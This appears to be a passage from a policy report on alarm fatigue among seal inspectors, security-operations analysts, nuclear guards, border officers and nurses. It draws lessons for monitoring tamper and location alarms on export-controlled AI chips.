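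The experiment also tested whether participants noticed changes in the screen's background color, which occurred up to four times during each inspection. Participants knew the color might change, but they detected only 40% to 60% of the changes. About half noticed most of the changes, and the other half noticed few or none. An inspector focused on serial numbers could similarly overlook a rack added since the last visit.

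In a follow-up, 15 employees checked a sample of the facility's list instead of all of it. They classified 95% to 97% of the seals correctly in every format. These scores probably overstate how well real inspectors would do, because the researchers put several discrepancies in every short list. Nobody in these tests had to stay alert through hundreds of matching entries before reaching one that was wrong.

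Real inspectors also have to keep track of where they are while a site escort leads them around. They should notice if the escort takes a roundabout route or seems to avoid part of the building. To study this, the Sandia team led 60 employees on a tour of an industrial building. Those who carried a map were better at pointing toward landmarks afterwards than those who never saw one. But they were slower to recognize things they hadn't been told to remember, possibly because they had been looking at the map.

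### How missed seals weaken a sample

Inspectors often examine a random sample of seals because checking all of them would take too long. A sample gives less protection if the inspector sometimes looks at a bad seal and passes it. If misses are independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one tampered seal is approximately:

1 − (1 − fd)^k

In this formula, f is the share of seals the inspector examines, d is the chance that they recognize a tampered seal when they examine it, and k is the number of tampered seals at the site.

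Suppose thieves have tampered with ten of a site's 1,000 seals and the inspector examines 200. If the inspector recognizes every bad seal they examine, the chance of finding at least one is about 89%. It falls to 78% if they miss 30% of them, as people did when searching for tools at 1% prevalence. With the 73% miss rate for the rarest items in the luggage game, the chance would be about 43%.

Misses may not be independent, because thieves could use the same kind of copy for all ten seals. An inspector who accepts one copy would then probably accept the rest. If the inspector recognizes either every copy or none, the last two figures fall to about 63% and 24%. Examining more seals would help little if the inspector can't recognize the copy, but a second inspector using a different method might catch it.

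### When software looks first

Image-recognition software could reduce how much material people have to search. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IAEA is interested in using it to review surveillance images, and cites evidence that people can perform better with a model's help even if the model is only modestly accurate. Sandia has studied such tools in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* and the effects of their mistakes on reviewers in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*. Even a very good model makes some errors, and a wrong conclusion about a country's nuclear material could have serious consequences.

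Research on mammograms suggests that a model's misses can mislead people who would otherwise have searched for themselves. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) gave people a computer aid that marked possible tumors. People who used the aid to look for several kinds of target did not show the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. But they were more likely to misidentify a tumor outside the area the aid had marked.

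Changes in how rare tampering is among the images could help explain both results. Suppose 100 of a million surveillance images show tampering, and the software marks 90 of those along with 1% of the harmless images. Reviewers would get about 10,100 marked images, of which about one in 112 would show tampering, compared with one in 10,000 before. They would therefore see tampering from time to time among the marked images. The other ten cases would be among about 990,000 unmarked images, a rate of one in 99,000. A reviewer who also searched those images would be looking for a target about ten times rarer than it was without the software.

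## How cybersecurity analysts handle alerts

Cybersecurity analysts also rely on software for the first check. They work in security operations centers (SOCs), which monitor an organization's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. Their job is probably the existing one most like reading alarms from AI chips, because they judge signals about machines they can't see, and attackers want their activity to look harmless.

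### From detection rule to closure

An alert starts with a detection rule, which describes activity that might be part of an attack, such as a computer contacting a known malicious address. Attackers can get past a narrow rule by changing a detail, while a broad rule also flags a lot of ordinary activity. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), analysts had significantly more work when rules were broad, put no limit on repeated alerts, or treated failed attacks like successful ones.

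Alerts from many tools go to a central system, which may merge duplicates, block some traffic automatically or hold back alerts that seem unimportant. Some security operations centers use AI for this step, as Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Others use risk-based alerting, which Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) examine in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* This method scores alerts about the same user or computer together and sends them to an analyst only when their combined risk passes a threshold. For example, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be too minor to review, but all three on one machine within a day might warrant a review.

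The next step is triage. An analyst, often a junior one, looks up what the machine does, who owns it and whether anyone has planned work on it. Many SOCs have a "playbook" that lists the steps. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a senior colleague or a customer. An outsourced SOC may not be able to do more than escalate. One analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said their team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications.

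A real alert can be lost at any of these stages. A filter may hold it back, or it may wait unopened until it is too late to help. An analyst may close it out of habit because dozens like it were harmless, or may escalate it to someone who does nothing. Alarm fatigue can explain the unopened alert and the habitual closure, but not a badly set filter, and it is only one possible reason for failing to act on an escalation.

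### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The "99%" in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. Survey respondents who gave figures differed widely. One said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were legitimate.

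The interviews showed that many "false positives" are correct detections of harmless activity, which some analysts call benign triggers. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company deliberately keeps for an old system. These alerts are like hospital alarms that are valid but nonactionable. They may explain why the SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem, since staff may not blame a tool for an accurate alert.

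Analysts often can't recognize a benign trigger without context. One SOC investigated a surge of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks didn't know what was causing the traffic.

Analysts also face conflicting incentives. Some SOCs judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. At outsourced SOCs, interviewees said analysts escalate too much because they fear missing something and looking incompetent. That protects the analyst but passes false alarms on to the customer, who may start to discount the SOC's warnings. If chip owners had to report every unconfirmed location to BIS, the US export control office, its staff could start to discount those reports too.

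### What one center's logs contain

Interviews can't establish how many alerts are real. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues came closer to an answer by analyzing 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, recorded between 2018 and 2022, and sorting the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

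| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

An automatic system handled about 45% of these alerts, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left about 13,800 a day for the SOC's nine members. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds per alert. Each would have faced roughly 1,500 alerts a day, about five times the most that a process plant operator is supposed to manage. They can't have investigated every alert, although they could have dismissed many in groups.

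The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from only three attacks, which produced 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. An analyst could have skipped almost all the alerts from the largest attack and still caught it, but could have missed the smallest by skipping one alert. The share of real alerts that staff answer may therefore be a poor guide to the share of attacks they catch. The same would be true of AI chips if one theft set off hundreds of alarms and another only one.

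In the attack that triggered a single alert, someone mined cryptocurrency through an internal account. The SOC caught it, even though it had almost 25,000 alerts that day. The SOC had written a rule for cryptocurrency mining after network alerts missed an earlier case. A real alert can stand out among thousands of false ones if it comes from a rule that analysts have reason to take seriously.

The attack with 1,101 alerts took longer to stop. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an intruder got into a server through a database account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other computers. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11 a.m., about three and a half hours after that alert. Habituation seems an unlikely explanation for the delay because the number of alerts was so abnormal, and thin night staffing is at least as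 plausible. In the center's records of attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m.

Some attacks never reached the analysts as useful alerts. Network monitoring detected seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and users or other sources reported the other four. These figures cover only one type of monitoring at one unusually open research network. They also leave out undiscovered attacks, some of which could have triggered the alerts of unknown cause.

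Yang and colleagues found benign triggers hard to identify even with help from the SOC's own analysts. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. Vulnerability scans and penetration tests by outside contractors set off another 2.7 million alerts. An attacker who disguised their activity as one of these authorized tests would have a good chance of having the resulting alerts dismissed.

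Filtering alerts can also discard evidence. The center's monitoring tool combined scans of many computers into one alert and left out the list of targets, so only 52% of the alerts identified a victim. The researchers had to recover the missing victims from much larger connection logs, which the center deletes after two years. A summary alarm for 300 AI chips that failed a check would have the same weakness if it didn't list the chips.

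Ranking alerts avoids discarding them, but a real one may still be too far down the list for an analyst to reach. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based ranking on eight sets of alerts and reported an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. If the method performed as well on the Illinois center's 13,800 daily alerts, a real alert would have about 1,100 false ones ahead of it on average, compared with almost 3,900 if ranked by severity. An analyst who stopped after the first 500 could easily miss it with either method.

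### Experiments on analysts' decisions

Researchers have written a lot about alert fatigue in security operations centers (SOCs) but have seldom tested analysts' judgment directly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, cite a 2025 review of the subject by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* for the claim that fatigue makes SOC staff less efficient. Among 55 papers with user studies, Moosmann and colleagues found only one that asked SOC practitioners to triage alarms and explain their decisions, and it had four participants.

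In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) varied the share of false alarms while keeping the task the same. They recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing email lists and security courses. The participants played junior analysts and reviewed "impossible travel" alarms, which go off when someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Private networks and mobile devices can cause false alarms of this kind, much as network delays can make an AI chip seem to be in the wrong place. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% were false for the other. Nobody was told these rates or whether their decisions were right.

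| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms out of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time to review all alarms, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The two groups differed by nine percentage points in the mean share of real alarms they escalated. This difference was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms, so the experiment could have missed a moderate decline.

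The share of correct escalations fell mostly because so few of the second group's alarms were real. Even if that group had been as good as the first at telling real alarms from false ones, only about 30% to 40% of its escalations would have been correct. The longer review time is better evidence of a change in behavior. People who saw more false alarms did not give up, but spent longer on each alarm, about 21 seconds instead of 16. However, they had no other work to do, and the session lasted only about an hour.

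People may miss more threats when threats are very rare. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which rarity made people worse at detecting malicious emails, but only when 99% of emails were harmless. They also cite Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real, then tested both on a set with 32%. The group trained on more real alarms caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had learned what a threat looks like. Someone who reads alarms from AI chips might never see a confirmed case of tampering to learn from. Real threats were much more common in all of these experiments than in the Illinois data, where the rate was 0.01%.

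Moosmann and colleagues tested professionals on alerts from their own workplace. Twelve analysts at a European SOC had 30 minutes to judge six cases, two of them real, using their normal tools. They made the right decision 60 times out of 72 but correctly explained only 22 of those decisions. In one case, involving harmless traffic from software developers, 11 analysts made the right decision but only one correctly explained it. Some said the activity had felt normal. That kind of intuition is quick and usually right, but it could fail when an attacker imitates normal activity.

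The analysts were right in 19 of their 24 decisions about the two real cases. Four decisions were wrong and one was blank. Security software had already blocked the threat in both cases, which may have made them seem less serious. One of the weaker performers justified a decision by saying, "action was prevented, it is OK." But a blocked connection to an attacker's server can mean the computer is already infected.

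These figures come from 12 volunteers at one SOC, so they can't provide a general miss rate. The analysts also knew they were being tested, and true alarms were far more common in the test than in their daily work. The correct answer for one case is not entirely clear, because the paper's summary describes it as an obvious false alarm, while a footnote calls it a true alarm because that computer should never have produced the traffic.

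Analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the equipment database. The three best performers had different backgrounds, but all compared several sources before deciding. One of the worst performers finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who could explain their decisions, so a supervisor would need to read the reasons analysts record when they close alerts.

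### Two warnings that people discounted

The standard example of alert fatigue in cybersecurity is the 2013 breach at Target, a US retailer, in which attackers used malware to steal about 40 million payment card numbers. Splunk, which sells alert-management software, writes in *Preventing Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* that warnings of the attack were buried among a large number of other alerts.

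The known events don't fit that description very well. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's recently installed $1.6 million detection system identified the malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The Bangalore team had therefore already picked the alarm out from the rest. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. This was common practice because SOCs worry that the software could disrupt the business by acting on a false alarm.

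Target said in 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded that the company had failed to respond to several automated warnings. Both accounts are compatible with fatigue, since a team that has seen many false alarms may be too quick to dismiss a real one. But neither shows that fatigue was the cause, which would require knowing how many similar alarms the Minneapolis team had received and how it had handled them. The warning was escalated to people with the authority to act, and they misjudged it.

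Lost trust in alerts is easier to see at 3CX, which makes business phone software. In March 2023, attackers put malware into updates of its desktop app. Customers' security software began flagging the app around March 22, and some customers asked about it on the company's forum. 3CX's chief executive later told reporters that antivirus programs often flagged such apps by mistake. The company had run the file through a public scanning service, which found nothing, and had not investigated further. Security firms publicly identified the attack a week after the first warnings.

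This resembles the cry-wolf effect, because earlier false alarms made the harmless explanation seem likely. There is no sign that 3CX's staff were overwhelmed by the number of alerts. Their check was too weak, because scanners that mostly recognize known malware can easily miss something new. The warning was also about the company's own product, which it had good reason to believe was safe. A chip maker would be in a similar position if its AI chips started failing integrity checks after one of its own software updates.

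### Why surveys of ignored alerts are weak evidence

Companies that sell security products often publish striking figures on ignored alerts. *How to Solve the Problem of Alert Fatigue* (Yadav, 2025), a post by a marketing executive at the security company Cyjax, says that "up to 62%" of alerts are ignored, citing unnamed studies. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* says that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated and credits a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, has also surveyed hundreds of security professionals about their frustration with such tools, according to *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* in Urgent Communications.

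Companies that sell ways to reduce alerts have a reason to choose survey questions and headlines that make the problem look large, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. Surveys also usually rely on people's estimates of what happens to alerts rather than counts from logs. A manager may not know how many alerts the night shift leaves unopened, and analysts may be reluctant to admit that they close alerts without reading them. The true share of alerts that go unread could therefore be higher or lower than the surveys suggest.

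The meaning of "ignored" is often unclear. An ignored alert could be one that nobody opened, a duplicate that software merged with another, or one that an analyst recognized as harmless at a glance. At the Illinois center, software handled 45% of alerts without human involvement. A survey could count all of these alerts as uninvestigated, even though the system had blocked many of the addresses behind them.

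The share of false positives depends just as much on definitions. *What Percentage of SOC Alerts Are False Positives*, another vendor's page, gives a range of 46% to 83%. At the Illinois center, the share ranges from under a quarter to more than 99.9%, depending on whether benign triggers, failed attacks and alerts of unknown cause count as false. Some widely quoted figures don't measure this share. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* reports that 73% of security teams consider false positives their main detection challenge, which could be true whether 10% or 90% of their alerts were false.

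## False alarms among nuclear guards and border officers

Guards at nuclear sites protect sealed material from deliberate break-ins, so their work is probably the closest match for responding to tamper alarms on AI chips. Unlike cybersecurity analysts, they can go and look at whatever set off an alarm. Guards failed to do so in a well-documented case at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for its nuclear weapons.

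### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on an outside wall with a hammer. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer. Investigators had started work within days of the breach and interviewed guards, alarm station operators and officials. According to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, a post by the watchdog group POGO, the protesters sang and chanted at the building until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

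Officers already inside the building did no better. One, whose post was right beside where the protesters came in, checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. Site rules allowed such cameras for this purpose only if they were locked in position, partly because an intruder could see where a moving camera was pointing and stay out of its view. The camera showed the protesters, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers.

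The first officer to reach the scene at first stayed in his vehicle, answering a call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and "surrendered." He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

Some equipment had also failed. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. A second security feature, which the public version of the findings does not identify, was not working either, and nobody could say for how long. Investigators thought it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Staff had tested it by checking that it sent a signal, but had not checked that all its functions worked.

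An Energy Department review in May 2012 had indicated that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. This may well have been correct, since the sensors did go off in July. But the review covered only the alarm system, so it didn't show whether guards would act on the alarms.

### What Congress heard about false alarms

The subject came up again at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in March 2013, when the chairman spoke of "chronic false alarms" at Y-12. The details came from three advisers whom the energy secretary had asked to review how the department managed security at its most sensitive sites. *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2013), the printed record of the hearing, includes their letters and testimony.

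Norman Augustine, a former Under Secretary of the Army, wrote that staff had come to accept a false alarm rate "surpassing by orders of magnitude" anything he had encountered. He said guards worked 12-hour shifts, dealt with hundreds of false and nuisance alarms each month, and could hope never to meet a real threat in their careers. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general, testified that Y-12 had started using a new security system early in 2012 even though its flaws were widely known. He thought the resulting alarms had conditioned the guards to account for alarms instead of hurrying toward them. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that the guards did not realize the fence alarms were real.

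The guards were probably not overwhelmed by hundreds of false alarms a month. Even 900 a month would be only 30 a day, well below the 144 a day that the process industries consider acceptable for one operator. Storms could have caused bursts that do not show up in a daily average, and driving to a fence takes longer than looking at a camera. Still, if false alarms affected the guards' response, it was more likely because the guards had stopped believing the alarms than because there were too many to handle. Someone who reads alarms from AI chips could likewise lose trust in them even with a light workload.

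The advisers' opinions are useful but do not prove the cause. They visited Y-12 and spoke with guards, but they had about seven weeks to look at several sites, and the energy secretary had not asked them to investigate the break-in. No one presented figures on how quickly guards responded before false alarms became common, or at sites with fewer false alarms.

### Fatigue and the other causes

Lost trust could explain some of what went wrong that night, but not all of it.

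| What went wrong | Could lost trust explain it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody promptly sent an officer | Yes | No working fixed camera to show what had set off the alarms |
| An officer silenced an alarm without looking outside | Yes | Work crews who arrived without warning |
| An officer missed the protesters on camera | Partly, if the officer expected to see nothing | An unsuitable camera and the rarity of intruders |
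| Officers took the hammering for maintenance | Partly | Work crews who arrived without warning |
| The first officer on the scene did not secure it | No, because he was facing the protesters | A belief that they were harmless, or poor training |

The broken camera probably made the false alarms more harmful. When a device failed at Y-12, managers often relied on a "compensatory measure," such as sending an officer to look at the area whenever an alarm went off. Augustine heard that about 60 such measures were in place. An officer then had to go to the fence for a check that should have taken seconds on a screen. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people kept checking a very unreliable alarm if they could do so quickly and had time. Guards with broken cameras had no quick way to check, and they had little reason to expect that a slow check would find anything.

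Investigators also heard that officers were not told at the start of a shift which devices were broken, and often found out only when they tried to use one during an alarm.

The guards could easily explain strange noises as unannounced maintenance. Officers said that workers often appeared outside the building without warning, even at night. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for Y-12, questioned this. Site officials confirmed that crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said that the guards' employer helped approve the work. Investigators could not reconcile the accounts. Either way, the officers on duty didn't know that no crew was due, but they could have found out by phone. Data centers also have frequent maintenance, so people responding to tamper alarms there would need a reliable schedule to check.

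Y-12's contracts made both problems harder to fix. One company ran the site and maintained the sensors and cameras, while another employed the guards. The company responsible for repairing the sensors therefore did not have to answer the false alarms, and the guards who did had no power to make repairs. The site operator also ranked cameras as less than critical, so their repairs could wait, whereas the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas gave its cameras the highest priority. Y-12 repaired the broken camera within days of the break-in. A similar split could arise with AI chips if a chip maker designed the sensors, a cloud company maintained them and a government office had to follow up the alarms.

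Reports of serious problems also failed to reach the people who could have acted on them. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led a task force on how NNSA oversaw security at its sites, told the hearing that lower-level staff knew about the problems but middle managers had suppressed their reports. In her prepared statement, she said that NNSA's security leaders had emphasized containing costs at the expense of running the security program well. When a congressman asked whether cost-cutting by contractors had contributed to the break-in, she said it could have, because they may have cut maintenance staff.

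The Office of Inspector General's 2012 inquiry was cautious about the role of false alarms, citing a senior NNSA official's view that they and the overuse of compensatory measures "may have led to complacency" among the guards. The investigators also gave unjustified confidence in the quality of Y-12's security as a separate reason for complacency. A guard who distrusts the alarms thinks the sensors are poor, while an overconfident guard may think no one could get past the fences and sensors. Both would be slow to respond, so their behavior alone can't show which explanation is right.

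False alarms probably contributed to the delay at Y-12 but were not enough to cause it on their own, because the site had lost both a reliable sensor and a working camera at the same time. An operator who distrusted the sensor could still have seen the protesters at the fence on a working camera, and the guards might have hurried to the building without a camera if the sensor had been reliable.

### A new system with old sensors

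Three years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) examined the system that Alston had criticized. Y-12 had spent more than $50 million to install Argus, NNSA's standard system for monitoring alarms and controlling access. To save money, it connected Argus to the site's existing sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it came into use.

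The new system increased false alarms by 25%, which is less than the testimony might suggest. For every 100 false alarms under the old system, the new one would have produced about 125, so four-fifths of them would have occurred anyway. The guards may therefore have begun to lose trust in the alarms well before 2012. POGO's *'Extensive' Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such a Bad Idea* supports this, citing a *Washington Post* report that government investigators had warned of lax security at Y-12 at least two years before the break-in and had found cameras and sensors that did not work or gave false alarms.

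The auditors also analyzed 27 months of alarm data, from May 2012 to July 2014. On average, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators received, assessed and closed each month. The auditors did not describe the other alarms, but most were presumably routine events, such as equipment tests or authorized people opening doors, rather than intrusions. The PPV, or share of alarms caused by intrusions, was probably close to zero.

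As a rough calculation, suppose there were 300 false and nuisance alarms a month, the low end of "hundreds." Operators would then have dealt with about 8,100 over the 27 months, along with perhaps 15,000 routine alarms. The July break-in is the only intrusion the auditors mention from that period. Even if it set off 20 alarms, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would have been real, a PPV below 0.1%. The lowest PPV in the laboratory experiments on false alarms described earlier was 10%, about 100 times higher.

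Operators told the auditors that false and nuisance alarms repeatedly distracted them and made them less efficient. The site maps on their screens also slowed their responses, because the maps included unnecessary details, such as parking lots, and labeled places differently from the old system. Users had raised concerns about the maps almost six months before the changeover began. By October 2011, the list of problems had grown to almost 200, and staff considered 36 of them critical. The project manager postponed dealing with them until after the system was running, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings.

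The project still finished on time and within budget, and it met all its baseline requirements. A company or agency buying a monitoring system for AI chips could make the same mistake if it checked only that the sensors were installed and connected. It could instead accept the system only after operators had used it for several weeks and the number of false alarms had stayed below an agreed limit.

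Fixing the sensors later was expensive. NNSA had made $80 million available for the project, and the site estimated in a review that fully meeting the remaining security needs would cost about $300 million, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown. In the meantime, Y-12 used extra staff to make up for the system's weaknesses. NNSA was still replacing the sensors with the worst records when the audit appeared.

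### Limits on false alarms at US nuclear sites

Energy Department rules require sites to track their false and nuisance alarms and look for trends. For *Maintenance and Testing of Intrusion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2017), auditors from the department's Office of Inspector General checked how three sites maintained and tested their alarms. Their findings were favorable overall, but the Hanford Site in Washington State was tracking only some of its alarms.

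Hanford had two alarm systems. One protected nuclear material and the facilities that held it, and the other covered the remaining buildings. The site analyzed false alarms only from the first system, because contractor officials did not know they were required to analyze both. The same officers could be sent to either kind of alarm, depending on their assignment that day. The auditors warned that many false alarms from ordinary buildings might eventually affect how officers responded to alarms from the nuclear facilities, but did not report that this had happened. Hanford agreed to track false alarms from both systems, and officials began to review the figures at monthly security meetings.

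This matters for AI chips because one person may handle several kinds of alarm. Suppose an operator receives 50 alarms a day for slow location replies and one tamper alarm a week. An inspectorate that tracked only the tamper alarms could conclude that the operator had an easy job and a fairly reliable sensor. But the operator would have closed 350 harmless location alarms that week and might give the tamper alarm the same few seconds. People may be able to keep the two kinds separate if they look and sound different, but the audit did not test this.

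The auditors explain that when alarms exceed an established threshold, the site is supposed to find and correct the cause. They do not give the thresholds, and a figure that suits one site might not suit another. A limit on alarms per sensor helps engineers find bad equipment, but controlling workload requires a limit per person. Sandia's imaginary site, for example, had 272 sensors. If each raised one false alarm a day, none would stand out as faulty, but the alarm station would receive 272 a day. For one operator, that would be almost twice the level that the process industries consider acceptable. Neither kind of limit ensures that enough of the alarms are real for staff to keep believing them.

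Tracking is useful only if repairs follow, and repair lists can also fill up with invalid entries. At Pantex, the auditors found 56 open work orders for security equipment, some dating back to 2011. When officials reviewed them, only 17 were still valid. The other 39 were duplicates, already finished or no longer needed. Anyone looking for an urgent repair would have had to search a list in which about 70% of the entries were invalid.

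### Radiation alarms at borders

Border officers look for smuggled nuclear material using radiation portal monitors, which are large detectors on either side of a traffic lane that measure radiation from each passing vehicle. Many ordinary goods, including ceramic tiles, granite, fertilizer and some kinds of cat litter, are slightly radioactive and can set off the alarm. So can a driver who has recently had certain medical scans or treatments. In hospital terms, these alarms are valid but nonactionable, because the radiation is real but harmless.

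The share of alarms that are harmless depends on what passes through a crossing. Suppose 2,000 trucks use it each day and 1% carry enough natural radioactivity to set off the monitor. Officers would deal with 20 harmless alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If one truck a year carried smuggled material and set off the alarm, about one alarm in 7,300 would be real. To reduce the harmless alarms, a new monitor would need to distinguish between types of radioactive material. Measuring radiation more accurately would not necessarily help, since harmless cargo such as tiles would still be radioactive.

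Officers normally send a vehicle that sets off an alarm for a second inspection. They scan it again, use a handheld instrument to identify the radioactive material, and compare the result with the cargo documents. These fairly quick physical checks don't depend on trusting the first alarm, and the guards at Y-12 had no equivalent on the night of the break-in. However, the written procedure doesn't show how carefully officers do the checks after several thousand false alarms from harmless cargo such as tiles.

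A harmless explanation for an alarm can also be true but incomplete. If a smuggler hid nuclear material in a shipment of naturally radioactive tiles, an officer who checked only the documents would attribute the alarm to the tiles and let the truck through. The handheld instrument protects better because it measures the load itself, although shielding or a strong natural source could still hide the material. Raising the alarm threshold would spare officers many harmless alarms, but it would also make weak or shielded sources easier to smuggle.

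Similarly, an AI chip that fails an integrity check may have both an overdue software update and a tampered part. Staff could install the update and rerun the check instead of assuming the missing update caused the failure. A second failure would deserve much more attention than the first.

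## Measures that keep people responding

People respond better when more of their alarms are real, or when they have more time to check each one. Most measures that achieve either also delay or discard some real alarms. Studies usually report how many alarms a measure removed, but less often report whether staff then responded faster or what happened to the real alarms.

### Removing alarms at the source

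To reduce alarms, hospitals can widen the limits that set them off, wait a few seconds before sounding them, or fix the sensors. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers eight studies of such changes. One children's ward widened limits, added delays, changed electrodes daily and promptly disconnected patients who no longer needed monitoring. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and the researchers reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. Because the ward made several changes, it is impossible to tell which helped most.

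The clearest evidence that reducing alarms can harm patients comes from a randomized trial in a recovery room, where monitors sounded an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen fell below a set limit. Lowering the limit from 90% to 85% led to 61% fewer alarms. But genuine low oxygen lasting more than a minute became more common (an incidence of 6% instead of 2%), presumably because the alarms alerted nurses later. The researchers calculated that delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have removed about as many of them as the lower limit did, but it would also have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops.

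Better sensors seem to be a safer way to reduce alarms. In another trial, disposable electrode wires produced 29% fewer lost-signal alarms than reusable ones, with no reported harm to patients. These alarms don't reflect the patient's condition, so preventing them loses no medical information.

It is less clear whether nurses responded better once they had fewer alarms, because the review lists results for alarm counts and patient outcomes, not response times. One hospital ward got down to four alarms per patient per day, and emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. But the ward had also started monitoring every patient's oxygen levels, which could explain the improvement by itself.

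*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care program that changed the monitors' default settings and gave nurses standard training. Alarms fell by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but the researchers concluded that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Only 24 of the 39 nurses who answered the first survey completed the second, so the survey could have missed a modest improvement. The result is still plausible, because if a program removes real and false alarms in equal proportion, the share of alarms that are real (the PPV) stays the same, and nurses have no more reason to believe the next one.

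Training may raise the PPV. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of false alarms in intensive care fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses attended workshops, and the total number of alarms fell from 694 to 522. However, these figures imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. The workshops are unlikely to have caused that rise, so probably the patients differed or the observers judged alarms differently.

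The best evidence of faster responses comes from *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*. Nurses who used the reminder adjusted alarm limits, canceled unnecessary measurements and suspended alarms before procedures more often than a control group did. Their response times also improved, but that comparison is between the same nurses before and after using the reminder, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

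For AI chips, the equivalent of a wider limit is a longer permitted delay in the location check. Raising it from 10 to 15 milliseconds would allow many slow replies to pass, but a chip could then pass from up to about 2,250 kilometers away instead of 1,500. Repeating the check avoids this problem, because a distant chip can't produce even one fast reply. Taking retired chips off the list would also remove alarms, much as disconnecting patients did. But a thief could report a stolen chip as retired, so somebody would have to see the chip before it was taken off the list.

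### Alarms that show how likely they are to be real

Graded alarms give staff a reason to answer some alarms before others. The blood-pressure model described earlier predicts that this should help, and experiments with students support that prediction.

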